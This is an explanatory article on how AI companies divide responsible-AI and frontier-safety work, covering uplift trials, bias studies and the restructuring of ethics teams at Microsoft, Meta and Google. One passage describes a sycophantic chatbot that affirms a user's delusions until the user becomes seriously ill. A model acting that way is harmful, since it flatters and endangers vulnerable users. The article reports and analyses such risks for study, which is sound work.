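# Responsible-AI teams and frontier safety teams inside AI companies: how the work is divided and what the division shows

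## Two kinds of risk work and why companies housed them apart

Companies that develop large artificial intelligence (AI) models employ staff to identify and reduce the harm their models could do, and most of the larger companies have divided this work between two kinds of team. One kind deals with harm to people who use AI products today or are affected by decisions the products make, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or abusive content. The other deals with severe harm that the most capable models might cause or help someone to cause, such as a biological attack or damage done by a model acting against its operators' wishes. The two kinds of team have tended to report to different managers and recruit from different professional circles. Since 2020 several companies have cut, moved or dissolved teams of one kind or the other, and commentators have often read those changes as a sign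 of which risks a company takes more seriously.

A company's *responsible-AI team* works mainly on bias, fairness, privacy, product misuse and other harms to present users and groups. Its *frontier safety team* works mainly on severe risks from the most capable, or "frontier", models. Frontier safety staff run *dangerous-capability evaluations*, do *alignment* research, or both. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Alignment research is the study of how to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. Companies often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the abbreviation CBRN.

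Many writers use "responsible AI" more broadly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, uses the phrase to cover safety, security and robustness as well as fairness and privacy. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses it to cover both kinds of work. A team's name is therefore a weak guide to what its members do.

### What the teams do

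*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), published by OpenAI, is a detailed example of bias measurement. It tests whether ChatGPT answers the same request differently depending on the user's name. Because ChatGPT can store a name and use it in later conversations, the researchers could take the opening message of a real conversation and generate replies as if the user were Mary, then as if the user were John.

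One pair of replies is weak evidence, because the model varies its answers even for the same person. The researchers give the example of a request for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Over many runs, the mix of education and engineering answers shifted with the name, but the difference disappeared when they changed "5" to "some". To account for random variation, they had another language model compare hundreds of thousands of reply pairs and mark those whose differences reinforced a harmful stereotype. They then subtracted the rate of pairs that ran against the stereotype, so that chance variation would cancel out.

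The study covered six OpenAI models, 66 common tasks, two genders and four racial groups. Accuracy and clarity did not differ significantly between groups. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of reply pairs overall, but in more than 2% when users asked the older GPT-3.5 Turbo for a story. The finished models showed biases roughly 3 to 12 times smaller than the same models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Human raters agreed closely with the automated judgments about gender and less closely with those about race. The 66 tasks cover only about a third of what users ask, and Eloundou and colleagues could not determine how the differences affect people's lives.

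Responsible-AI teams also have to get somebody to act on their measurements. For *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) read 79 job advertisements from 2020 to 2022 and interviewed 14 people working in responsible AI. Engineers in these jobs build tools that test for bias. Managers try to persuade product staff to adopt new ways of working, and one researcher described doing a good deal of "translational work" between academic debates and product teams.

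Frontier safety teams ask how much more a person with little training could do with a model than without it. Researchers call the difference *uplift*. Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran an uplift trial on biological weapons in 2025. According to *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no comparable trial at DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI.

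A plan that scores well on paper may still fail in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices at the bench, independently of the AI companies' own safety teams. In the summer of 2025 they randomly divided 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, into two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues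 estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered participants slightly or helped them substantially.

The results differ for work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate on biology problems than novices without them, though the study had only 57 participants. The laboratory result is also dated. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed the laboratory participants' conversations with the models and found that the mid-2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They expect that new trials could find greater uplift.

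A frontier safety team has to turn mixed evidence of this sort into advice about a release. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections as a precaution because, based on its evaluations, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to develop CBRN weapons. By September 2026 Anthropic had reached a firmer conclusion. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the test report that accompanies a new model, it concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic calls this level CB-1. It placed the model below CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon.

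Companies publish bias results less consistently. Stanford HAI checked the reports for seven well-known models for scores on common responsible-AI benchmarks, including the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, and found that most were missing. It adds that the companies do run internal tests but seldom disclose them in a comparable form, so a missing score does not prove that a company did no testing.

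### Where the line between them runs

Four things usually distinguish the teams.

| | Responsible-AI team | Frontier safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Harm to present users and groups, much of it already on record | Severe harm, most of it still only possible |
| Methods | Comparisons between groups, audits, impact assessments | Uplift trials, attacks on the model by hired experts, tests without safeguards, research on training |
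| Training of staff | Computer science, law, philosophy, social science | Machine learning, with specialists in biology or computer security |
| Point in a model's life | Product design, launch and use | Training and the weeks before release |

The table describes tendencies. Rismani and Moon found that the most common type of job advertisement, 24 of the 79, sought technical researchers for topics that included fairness and privacy as well as safety and alignment. Most of these employers wanted a doctorate in computer science or a related field. Other posts do show the contrast in educational background. Another 14 advertisements were for researchers in law, philosophy or social science, and most of the five managers whom Rismani and Moon interviewed had studied non-technical subjects. The timing of the work also overlaps. Eloundou and colleagues measured bias in models both during and after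 training, while Anthropic monitors its models for misaligned behaviour after its own staff have begun to use them.

Some harms don't fit clearly into either category. Suppose a person with delusions talks to a chatbot every night for weeks, and the chatbot agrees with the delusions until the person becomes seriously ill. The injury is real and the victim is a current user, which suggests the case belongs to a responsible-AI team. But the fault lies in the model's tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it, which researchers call sycophancy, and correcting that is alignment work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed the risks discussed in the ethics and safety literatures separately, and they put "emotional over-reliance on AI" on the ethics list and sycophancy on the safety list. Dividing the work by professional training doesn't settle the question, because the expert the company needs is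 a clinician. Timing doesn't help much either, because the damage appears after weeks of use and the remedy may lie in retraining the model.

Such a case can also go entirely unnoticed. Stanford HAI describes a study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of the companion chatbot Replika, which identified harms ranging from verbal abuse to self-harm. It observes that harms from an ongoing relationship with a chatbot fall outside most AI safety frameworks, which were designed to address false statements and toxic outputs. Anthropic does test for responses to suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, but it reports the results in a chapter on safeguards, near its tests for child safety and political bias and separate from its chapters on catastrophic risk and alignment.

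The criteria divide differently for a model that manipulates voters. The harm falls on present citizens and on particular groups among them, so a responsible-AI team has a claim to the work. Bias testing is well suited to checking whether the model gives slanted answers to voters' questions. For the risk of someone using the model to run a propaganda campaign through many automated accounts, the natural test is the one used for weapons, which is to remove the safeguards and see how much the model can do. That test belongs before release, but much of the evidence about real manipulation will come during an election.

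Anthropic does both kinds of test and reports them in separate chapters of its system card. Election integrity appears under "bias and integrity", and automated influence campaigns appear under the safety of agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves. In the campaign test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic treated the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test had become too easy to reveal differences between strong models. The chapters show how the company classifies its tests, but they may not match the teams that ran them.

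Because the criteria disagree, managers have to decide who handles these cases. A *listed risk* is one that a company names in its own published principles or framework, and a *risk owner* is the person or team answerable for one listed risk. An unlisted harm may have no owner. How much an owner can achieve depends partly on the *reporting line*, the chain of managers from a team up to the chief executive or board, and partly on *decision rights*, the formal power to approve, delay or stop a model's training or release. A team may know a lot about a risk but have no decision rights over it.

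### How the teams began

Microsoft's early work on fairness developed in its research division, where researchers formed a group called FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) in the mid-2010s. Computer scientists in the group, such as Hanna Wallach, worked with scholars of media and society. In 2017 the company set up Aether, a committee of researchers and engineers that advised its leadership on difficult uses of AI. In 2019 it created an Office of Responsible AI, led by Natasha Crampton, a lawyer, to write company-wide rules. Microsoft also had an Ethics and Society team on the product side, which it eliminated in 2023.

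At Google, Margaret Mitchell, a computational linguist, started the Ethical AI team inside the research division in 2017. Her co-lead from 2018 was Timnit Gebru, a computer-vision researcher who had helped show that commercial face-analysis systems made most of their errors on women with darker skin. Google published its AI Principles the same year, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. A central group under Jen Gennai began to review products against the principles. Google later moved much of this work between departments.

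Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, started its responsible-AI work in 2018, the year of the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of its users' data. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led its applied machine-learning group until then, began building what became the Responsible AI team. Meta broke up that team in late 2023.

DeepMind had different origins. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the London laboratory in 2010 to build general-purpose AI, and Legg had already written about the dangers of very capable machines. Google bought it in 2014. By 2017 DeepMind had a technical safety group whose members, including Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna, came from machine learning and statistics. In October 2017 it opened a separate unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, to study the social effects of AI. So DeepMind housed the two kinds of work separately within one laboratory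 almost from the start.

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI to benefit humanity. Its early safety researchers included Dario Amodei, a physicist by training, and Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist. In 2017 they and colleagues at DeepMind published a method for training a system on human judgments of its behaviour, which became a basis for training chatbots. Amodei left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike moved to OpenAI the same year to lead its alignment work. OpenAI added two more frontier safety units in 2023.

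These dates suggest that the division began largely as one between companies. Microsoft, Google and Facebook had products with many users, and by 2018 they faced public complaints about what those products did. The researchers who founded DeepMind and OpenAI had few users and were trying to build something that did not yet exist. Work on dangerous capabilities came later still, because models had to be of some use to an attacker before it made sense to measure how much. On this reading, a company's teams reflect when it started and what it sold, as well as what its leaders feared.

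Founding a team does little to determine how much influence it will have later. Some companies chose *embedding*, placing risk staff inside the teams that build the models or products. A team can also end or change through *dismissal*, when its staff lose their jobs; *dispersal*, when managers spread them over other teams; or *transfer*, when they move together to a new part of the company. And a team may still exist formally while the company ignores its advice. Sociologists use *decoupling* for a gap between the policies and offices a company displays and what its staff do.

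### Two research communities

The companies hired from two academic communities that already had little to do with each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety research to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that machines more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. In 2016 Amodei and others turned such concerns into a list of engineering problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The field also owes much to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and gives great weight to preventing human extinction. AI ethics research draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Its researchers tend to see a system that reproduces existing injustice where safety researchers tend to see a badly specified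 objective.

Roytburg and Miller identify two arguments that keep the communities apart. Ethics researchers object that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI already harms. Those on the engineering side complain that demands for justice or inclusion are too general to build into a model. Both arguments concern the use of scarce resources, which inside a company means staff. If people with these views shared one team and one budget, they would probably argue over every hire.

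Recruitment adds to the separation. The researchers Rismani and Moon interviewed valued candidates who had published at the ethics community's main conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Safety researchers often publish preprints and blog posts instead, so a recruiter who looks for FAccT papers will overlook many of them. Rismani and Moon gathered job advertisements from a mailing list on fairness in machine learning and from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism.

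Two studies have tried to measure how separate the two fields are. In one, Roytburg and Miller used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, along with their authors, by field. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined authors in the same category, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Many researchers evidently touch on both subjects, however, since 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had keywords from both fields somewhere in their work.

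Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the latter of whom also works at Google DeepMind, examined what the papers say about the other field. They assembled 3,555 papers available by July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection, which the two researchers enlarged with work from 35 laboratories and individual authors. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and score it from 1 to 4 on two scales. *Engagement* measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions. *Integration* measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. A score of 3 or more counts as high, which yields four classes:

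| Class | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Three quarters of the ethics papers never mention AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never mention AI ethics. Open hostility is rare, but more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%). Safety papers more often mention ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing them in depth.

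The 95.4% figure needs careful reading because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring puts any paper with two low scores into that class. A technical paper on making an image classifier more robust would be counted as disengaged even if its authors had no opinion about AI ethics. The researchers checked 272 of the scores by hand. Their agreement with the model was modest at first, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the higher values are not an independent check. Errors of this size could shift papers among the three small classes, but they are unlikely to overturn the finding that most papers in each field do not discuss the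 other.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, careers or company structure, so their results cannot show whether separate teams caused the two literatures' lack of engagement or resulted from it. They did find that the literatures share many concerns, including badly designed benchmarks, models that nobody can explain, malicious use and weak governance. The overlap is smallest in technical work on robustness, where 20% of the disengaged papers address resistance to attack and none of the 59 bridging papers do.

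## Cutting and dispersing ethics teams: Microsoft and Meta, 2020 to 2023

Between September 2022 and November 2023, Microsoft and Meta closed three teams that worked on the social effects of their products. The companies dealt with the staff differently, but press coverage tended to treat all three closures as cuts. Popular Science's headline *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* was accurate in March 2023, but the team had about seven people by then. Eight months later, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and gave the members other jobs in the company. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) and Zee Business' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups* both describe that event, though their headlines might seem to be about different ones.

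A company that dismisses staff loses their knowledge. If it disperses them instead, it keeps that knowledge but may leave no one responsible for the team's old task. A transfer usually preserves the task as well. A company can therefore lose most of its capacity for ethics work without dismissing anyone, and it can also dismiss a few people without losing much. For comparison, the table includes a later round of job losses among Meta's product reviewers.

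| Date | Team | People affected | What happened to them | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Responsible Innovation, Meta | About two dozen | Meta planned to reassign most of them but did not guarantee everyone a job | Mostly dispersal |
| October 2022 | Ethics and Society, Microsoft | All but about seven of a team that once had about 30 | Most moved elsewhere in Microsoft | Dispersal |
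| March 2023 | Ethics and Society, Microsoft | About seven | Lost their jobs | Dismissal |
| November 2023 | Responsible AI, Meta | About 25 | Most went to generative AI, the rest to AI infrastructure | Dispersal |
| October 2025 | Risk organisation, Meta | More than 100 | Lost their jobs | Dismissal |

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Most public information about this team comes from Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a newsletter report based on interviews with current and former employees and audio of a staff meeting. The team was largest in 2020, when it had roughly 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. Platformer gives no headcount for the two years in between, so the reorganisation may have moved fewer than 23 people.

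The team helped product designers apply the principles and rules of the Office of Responsible AI, which survived the cuts, and wrote rules where none existed. One former employee told Platformer that people would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause and discussed them while they could still change the product. In its last months the team was looking for risks in Microsoft's plan to build OpenAI's models into all its products.

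One of those products was Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In a 2022 memo, the team reported that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. It proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to people who searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have made other changes. If the employees are right, the team could advise on a launch but had no authority over it.

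At the meeting after the October reorganisation, John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, told staff that the reason for it was very high pressure from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. He said much of the team would move to other parts of the company as a result. One employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. When others asked about the team's future, he said, "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving". Product teams would do more of the work, and the central group would give up some of its responsibilities.

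Popular Science reported that Montgomery had assured the remaining staff their jobs were safe, but in the remarks Platformer quotes, he says the team will survive and promises nothing about individual jobs. Those who stayed said that with so few people they struggled to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023 Montgomery told them on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. The recording is unusually direct evidence of a motive for the October dispersal, but not for the March dismissals, which were part of company-wide layoffs and may have had other causes.

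Microsoft answered that its investment in this work was growing. A spokesperson told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that over the previous six years the company had increased the number of people in product teams dedicated to its AI principles and had also enlarged the Office of Responsible AI, which reviews sensitive uses. The reply included no headcounts. The Office of Responsible AI did not yet exist in 2017, six years earlier, so staffing could have risen a great deal since then and still have fallen in the most recent year.

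### Meta's two teams

Margaret Stewart, a vice president at Meta, set up the company's Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to help product teams identify potential harms to society from what they were building. The team consulted academics, users and outside privacy specialists. It had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts, according to Taylor (2022) in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded the team. Meta told the Journal that it remained committed to the team's aims and would reassign most of its members, though some might not find new posts. The company had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had warned in July that teams would shrink.

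Meta's Responsible AI team worked more directly on AI systems. It started with 30 people in 2020, grew to nearly 40 and had shrunk to an estimated 25 by October 2023. These figures are best taken as approximate, because they come from Business Insider by way of Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, an article produced partly with AI tools. During this period, Meta merged the team with a social impact team and then reduced the staff. The team's purpose shifted towards legal compliance, and one insider described the new question as how "we make sure we don't break any laws or get sued again". Jerome Pesenti, who had run Meta's AI group, called the shift reasonable but said not everyone welcomed it. The team published more than 20 "system cards", which explain to the public how the recommendation systems on Facebook and Instagram work.

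In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta was breaking up its responsible-AI team, and Meta confirmed it. Most members went to the generative AI division, which Meta had formed that February to build products, and the others went to AI infrastructure. According to Verdict, a spokesperson said the changes would allow Meta "to better scale to meet our future needs" and that the staff would continue to support responsible-AI work across the company. That description fits a dispersal better than a transfer, in which the larger group would have stayed together under one manager with the same task.

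A few weeks earlier, Meta (2023) had told the British government that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team", and named privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency among the issues it worked on. Meta was responding to ministers, who had asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. An archived copy of the response is dated 20 October 2023, but the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which collects the companies' policies, gives the publication date as 27 October. News of the break-up was circulating by 19 November.

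The team did exist when Meta made the statement, and whoever drafted the statement may not have known of any plan to break up the team. The claim of continued investment is harder to reconcile with Business Insider's figures, which imply that the team had already lost more than a third of its staff, though the claim may still have been true of spending on tools or research. The statement named a team but did not commit Meta to keeping it, which made it less useful to a government trying to learn how Meta managed risk.

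### Meta's product reviewers after 2023

Meta's process for reviewing new products and features before launch is much better documented than the later work of either team. The reviews cover privacy and "integrity", the company's term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for product, oversees them. The US Federal Trade Commission has supervised Meta since a 2012 agreement about users' data, and employees say the agreement made privacy reviews compulsory.

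Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* covering 2024 reports that more than 3,000 people worked mainly on privacy, and that experts from several departments reviewed an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month. Their disagreements with product teams could go up to the chief executive. One of the eight standards they applied was fairness, including the risk to vulnerable groups, so their reviews partly overlapped with the work of a responsible-AI team.

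Changes began in 2025. In February The Information reported, as EMARKETER later noted, that Meta's privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches. In May *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, described internal documents setting out a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Previously, reviewers had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an instant decision listing the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People would still review projects that raised new kinds of risk or that a product team asked them to review.

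Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audited the results. According to the documents, Meta was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. These accounts are compatible if every such area contains some routine cases, but then much depends on how Meta decides a case is routine. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would remain with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

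Meta then cut jobs in October 2025. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), citing the New York Times, reported that most of those affected had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. In a memo to staff, Protti gave no number and attributed the cuts to a move from individual manual reviews to a more consistent automated process. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* reported that, in the same round, Meta folded a group known as GSP into a newly named unit for regulatory compliance, although some GSP roles were also affected.

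By March 2026 Meta had expanded the privacy review into a company-wide Risk Review. According to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026), AI fills in documents, checks proposals and code for problems while engineers are still working, and makes the first assessment in most cases. Experts check the AI's accuracy and focus on new or high-impact cases. Meta now intends manual work to be "the fallback — not the default".

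The next edition of Meta's *Privacy progress update*, which covers 2025, gives an average of 1,800 reviews a month. It describes hundreds of standard requirements that product teams can apply themselves, and a procedure for senior experts to decide cases the requirements don't cover. It omits the number of privacy staff, and its account of the review no longer mentions appeals to the chief executive, though this doesn't prove that Meta abolished them. Comparisons with the earlier edition are limited because the later text comes from Meta's British site and counts a broader set of reviews.

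Reuters found that in early 2026 Meta had considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60% and giving their work to AI agents. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, Meta dropped the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short. In November 2026 employees told the Guardian that some content-moderation teams had half or two-thirds of their former staff and that AI systems were removing posts they should have left up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's reply that its newest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting on violating content. Both sides' evidence concerns posts that users have already published, so it doesn't show how well Risk Review judges products before launch.

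### Did the work continue?

Both companies argue that ethics and privacy work is more effective close to the people who build products. A central team often sees a product late, when changes are expensive, whereas a specialist in the product team can object while the design can still change. Scale also matters to Meta, which conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI because "humans can only do so much", but that people must keep a check on the systems.

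Former employees reply that product teams have neither the training nor the incentive to do this work well. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that their managers do not mainly judge them on privacy. In his experience, which predates the current process, some self-assessments had turned into box-checking and missed significant risks. Meta's progress updates, however, list privacy as a core part of how it evaluates its engineering teams. Both could be accurate, since Allyn and Bond report that product teams are also judged on how quickly they launch. The teams' incentive to protect privacy therefore depends on which measure prevails when the two conflict.

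His objection applies more strongly to Meta's 2025 process, in which engineers without ethics expertise complete a questionnaire, than to the earlier dispersals, which moved ethicists into product teams. The former Microsoft staff worried instead that nobody would be left to look at the design of AI products as a whole. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft had embedded ethical principles across the organisation, but that this was "probably not long-term stable" without an additional central team.

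There is very little evidence about what the dispersed staff did next. Microsoft and Meta both said the work would continue, but neither said how many of the reassigned staff still spent their time on it. The best testimony comes from the seven people who stayed in Ethics and Society, who said their team was too small to carry out its plans. Meta's product reviews did continue, and in greater numbers if its own figures are comparable. But the number of reviews is a poor guide to their quality. A better measure would be how often the automated process approves something that an experienced reviewer would have stopped. Meta's audits may measure this, but its published descriptions of the programme give no error rate.

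### Ethics staff and the wider layoffs

The closures coincided with heavy job losses across the technology industry. Microsoft announced in January 2023 that it would lay off about 10,000 people, roughly 5% of its workforce. Meta cut 13% of its staff in 2022. In March 2023 it announced another 10,000 layoffs and closed 5,000 vacancies, in what Zuckerberg called the "year of efficiency". Both companies were closing and merging teams of many kinds, so the loss of an ethics team is weak evidence that managers singled it out.

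Whether ethics staff fared worse than their colleagues depends on who is counted. Microsoft dismissed all seven people left in Ethics and Society, compared with 5% of staff across the company. Those seven were about 23% of the 30 people on the team in 2020, still well above the company's rate. But the fairest comparison would count everyone at Microsoft who did such work, including staff in the product teams and the Office of Responsible AI. If there were 140 of them, seven dismissals would match the company-wide 5%, and if there were more, the rate would be lower. This calculation leaves out any who lost jobs elsewhere in the company, including any former team members whom Microsoft had moved the previous October.

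The figures for Meta are also inconclusive. The Responsible AI team shrank from nearly 40 people to about 25, a much steeper drop than a 13% cut, but that drop spans both rounds of layoffs and may include people who resigned or changed teams. In 2025 Meta cut just over 100 reviewers, who would make up about 3% of the 3,000 people who had worked mainly on privacy if they all belonged to that group. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta cut 600 jobs that same week in Superintelligence Labs, its main AI division. News coverage is another source of bias, because reporters are far more likely to write about the end of a seven-person ethics team than the end of a payroll team of the same size.

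Small teams that earn no revenue are vulnerable to cuts whenever a company looks for savings, whatever they work on. Michael Bennett, who leads responsible-AI work at Northeastern University, suggested to TechTarget that Meta may have judged that its Responsible AI team contributed too little to revenue. A legal duty gives some protection, but it seems to protect the work more than the people who do it. Meta kept its privacy reviews running even as it dismissed reviewers, and its Responsible AI team had already shifted towards compliance when Meta broke it up.

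## Moving teams between departments: Google, 2020 to 2026

Google changed its responsible-AI teams mainly by transferring them. From 2022 it moved them into a compliance office, the trust and safety department and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. In 2026 it decided to move a DeepMind unit into the department that handles its lobbying. A transfer is harder to judge than a layoff because everyone may keep their job while the team gets a new manager, loses access to the newest models or takes on different duties.

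| Date | Team | New home | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Office of Compliance and Integrity | More centralised governance |
| Early 2024 | About 90% of Responsible Innovation | Trust and safety | To put the work at the centre of an established safety programme |
| April 2024 | Responsible-AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind | To be closer to where Google builds its models |
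| August 2026 (decision) | DeepMind's responsibility unit, about 90 people | Global affairs | To bring responsibility teams closer together |

Google cited closeness to the people building its models as a reason for moving teams only in April 2024. Its other explanations were about bringing responsibility work together in one place. These goals can conflict, because a team can't always be in the same department as both its fellow reviewers and the engineers whose work it reviews.

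### The Ethical AI team

The reorganisations began after a dispute in Google Research. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left after a disagreement over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. She says Google fired her. Mitchell then used an automated script to search her own email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents out of its systems.

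That same week Google put its responsible-AI groups under one executive, Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, described the change as an attempt to stabilise the groups. *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*, which describes both departures as dismissals, reports that Croak was to lead a new centre of expertise in responsible AI. The change gave the researchers a more senior manager, but she could not by herself settle whether they were free to publish criticism of a technology the company was about to sell.

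### What happened in 2023

Google's main reorganisation of 2023 came in April, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a laboratory inside Google Research, to form Google DeepMind. Fortune (2023) reported that Google Research, now under James Manyika, would continue to work on responsible AI, along with privacy, quantum computing, health and climate. The merger therefore left Google's responsible-AI researchers in a different organisation from many of the colleagues who built the models they studied.

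Staff complained that spring that Google was moving too fast. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two reviewers had recommended against releasing Bard, Google's first public chatbot, and that their director, Jen Gennai, had removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai told the newspaper that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks. By either account, the reviewers had no authority to decide whether Bard launched.

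Gennai's team was still intact at the end of the year. Its break-up became public only in early 2024, though it is easy to group with the closures at Microsoft and Meta.

### Responsible Innovation and its split

Jen Gennai helped write Google's AI Principles and in 2018 founded the Responsible Innovation team to apply them. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, the team's experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice checked whether products met the company's commitments on fairness, privacy, safety and benefit to society. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* reports that the company enlarged the team that year and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity.

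According to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, engineers starting on a model, dataset or product feature could bring questions to experts' office hours or ask for adversarial fairness testing, in which testers try to provoke unfair results. Before launch, they could request a review against the AI Principles. Reviewers identified possible harms and rated the risk by how severe the harm would be if safeguards were missing or failed. They also drew on lessons from thousands of reviews going back to 2019.

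Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that most of the company could choose whether to seek the reviewers' guidance, although Gennai encouraged people to come early. The team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of Bard. That is about ten a week for roughly 30 people, a heavy load if each review was thorough. The count does not show how many projects launched without a review, and a voluntary system is likely to miss the managers who care least about the principles.

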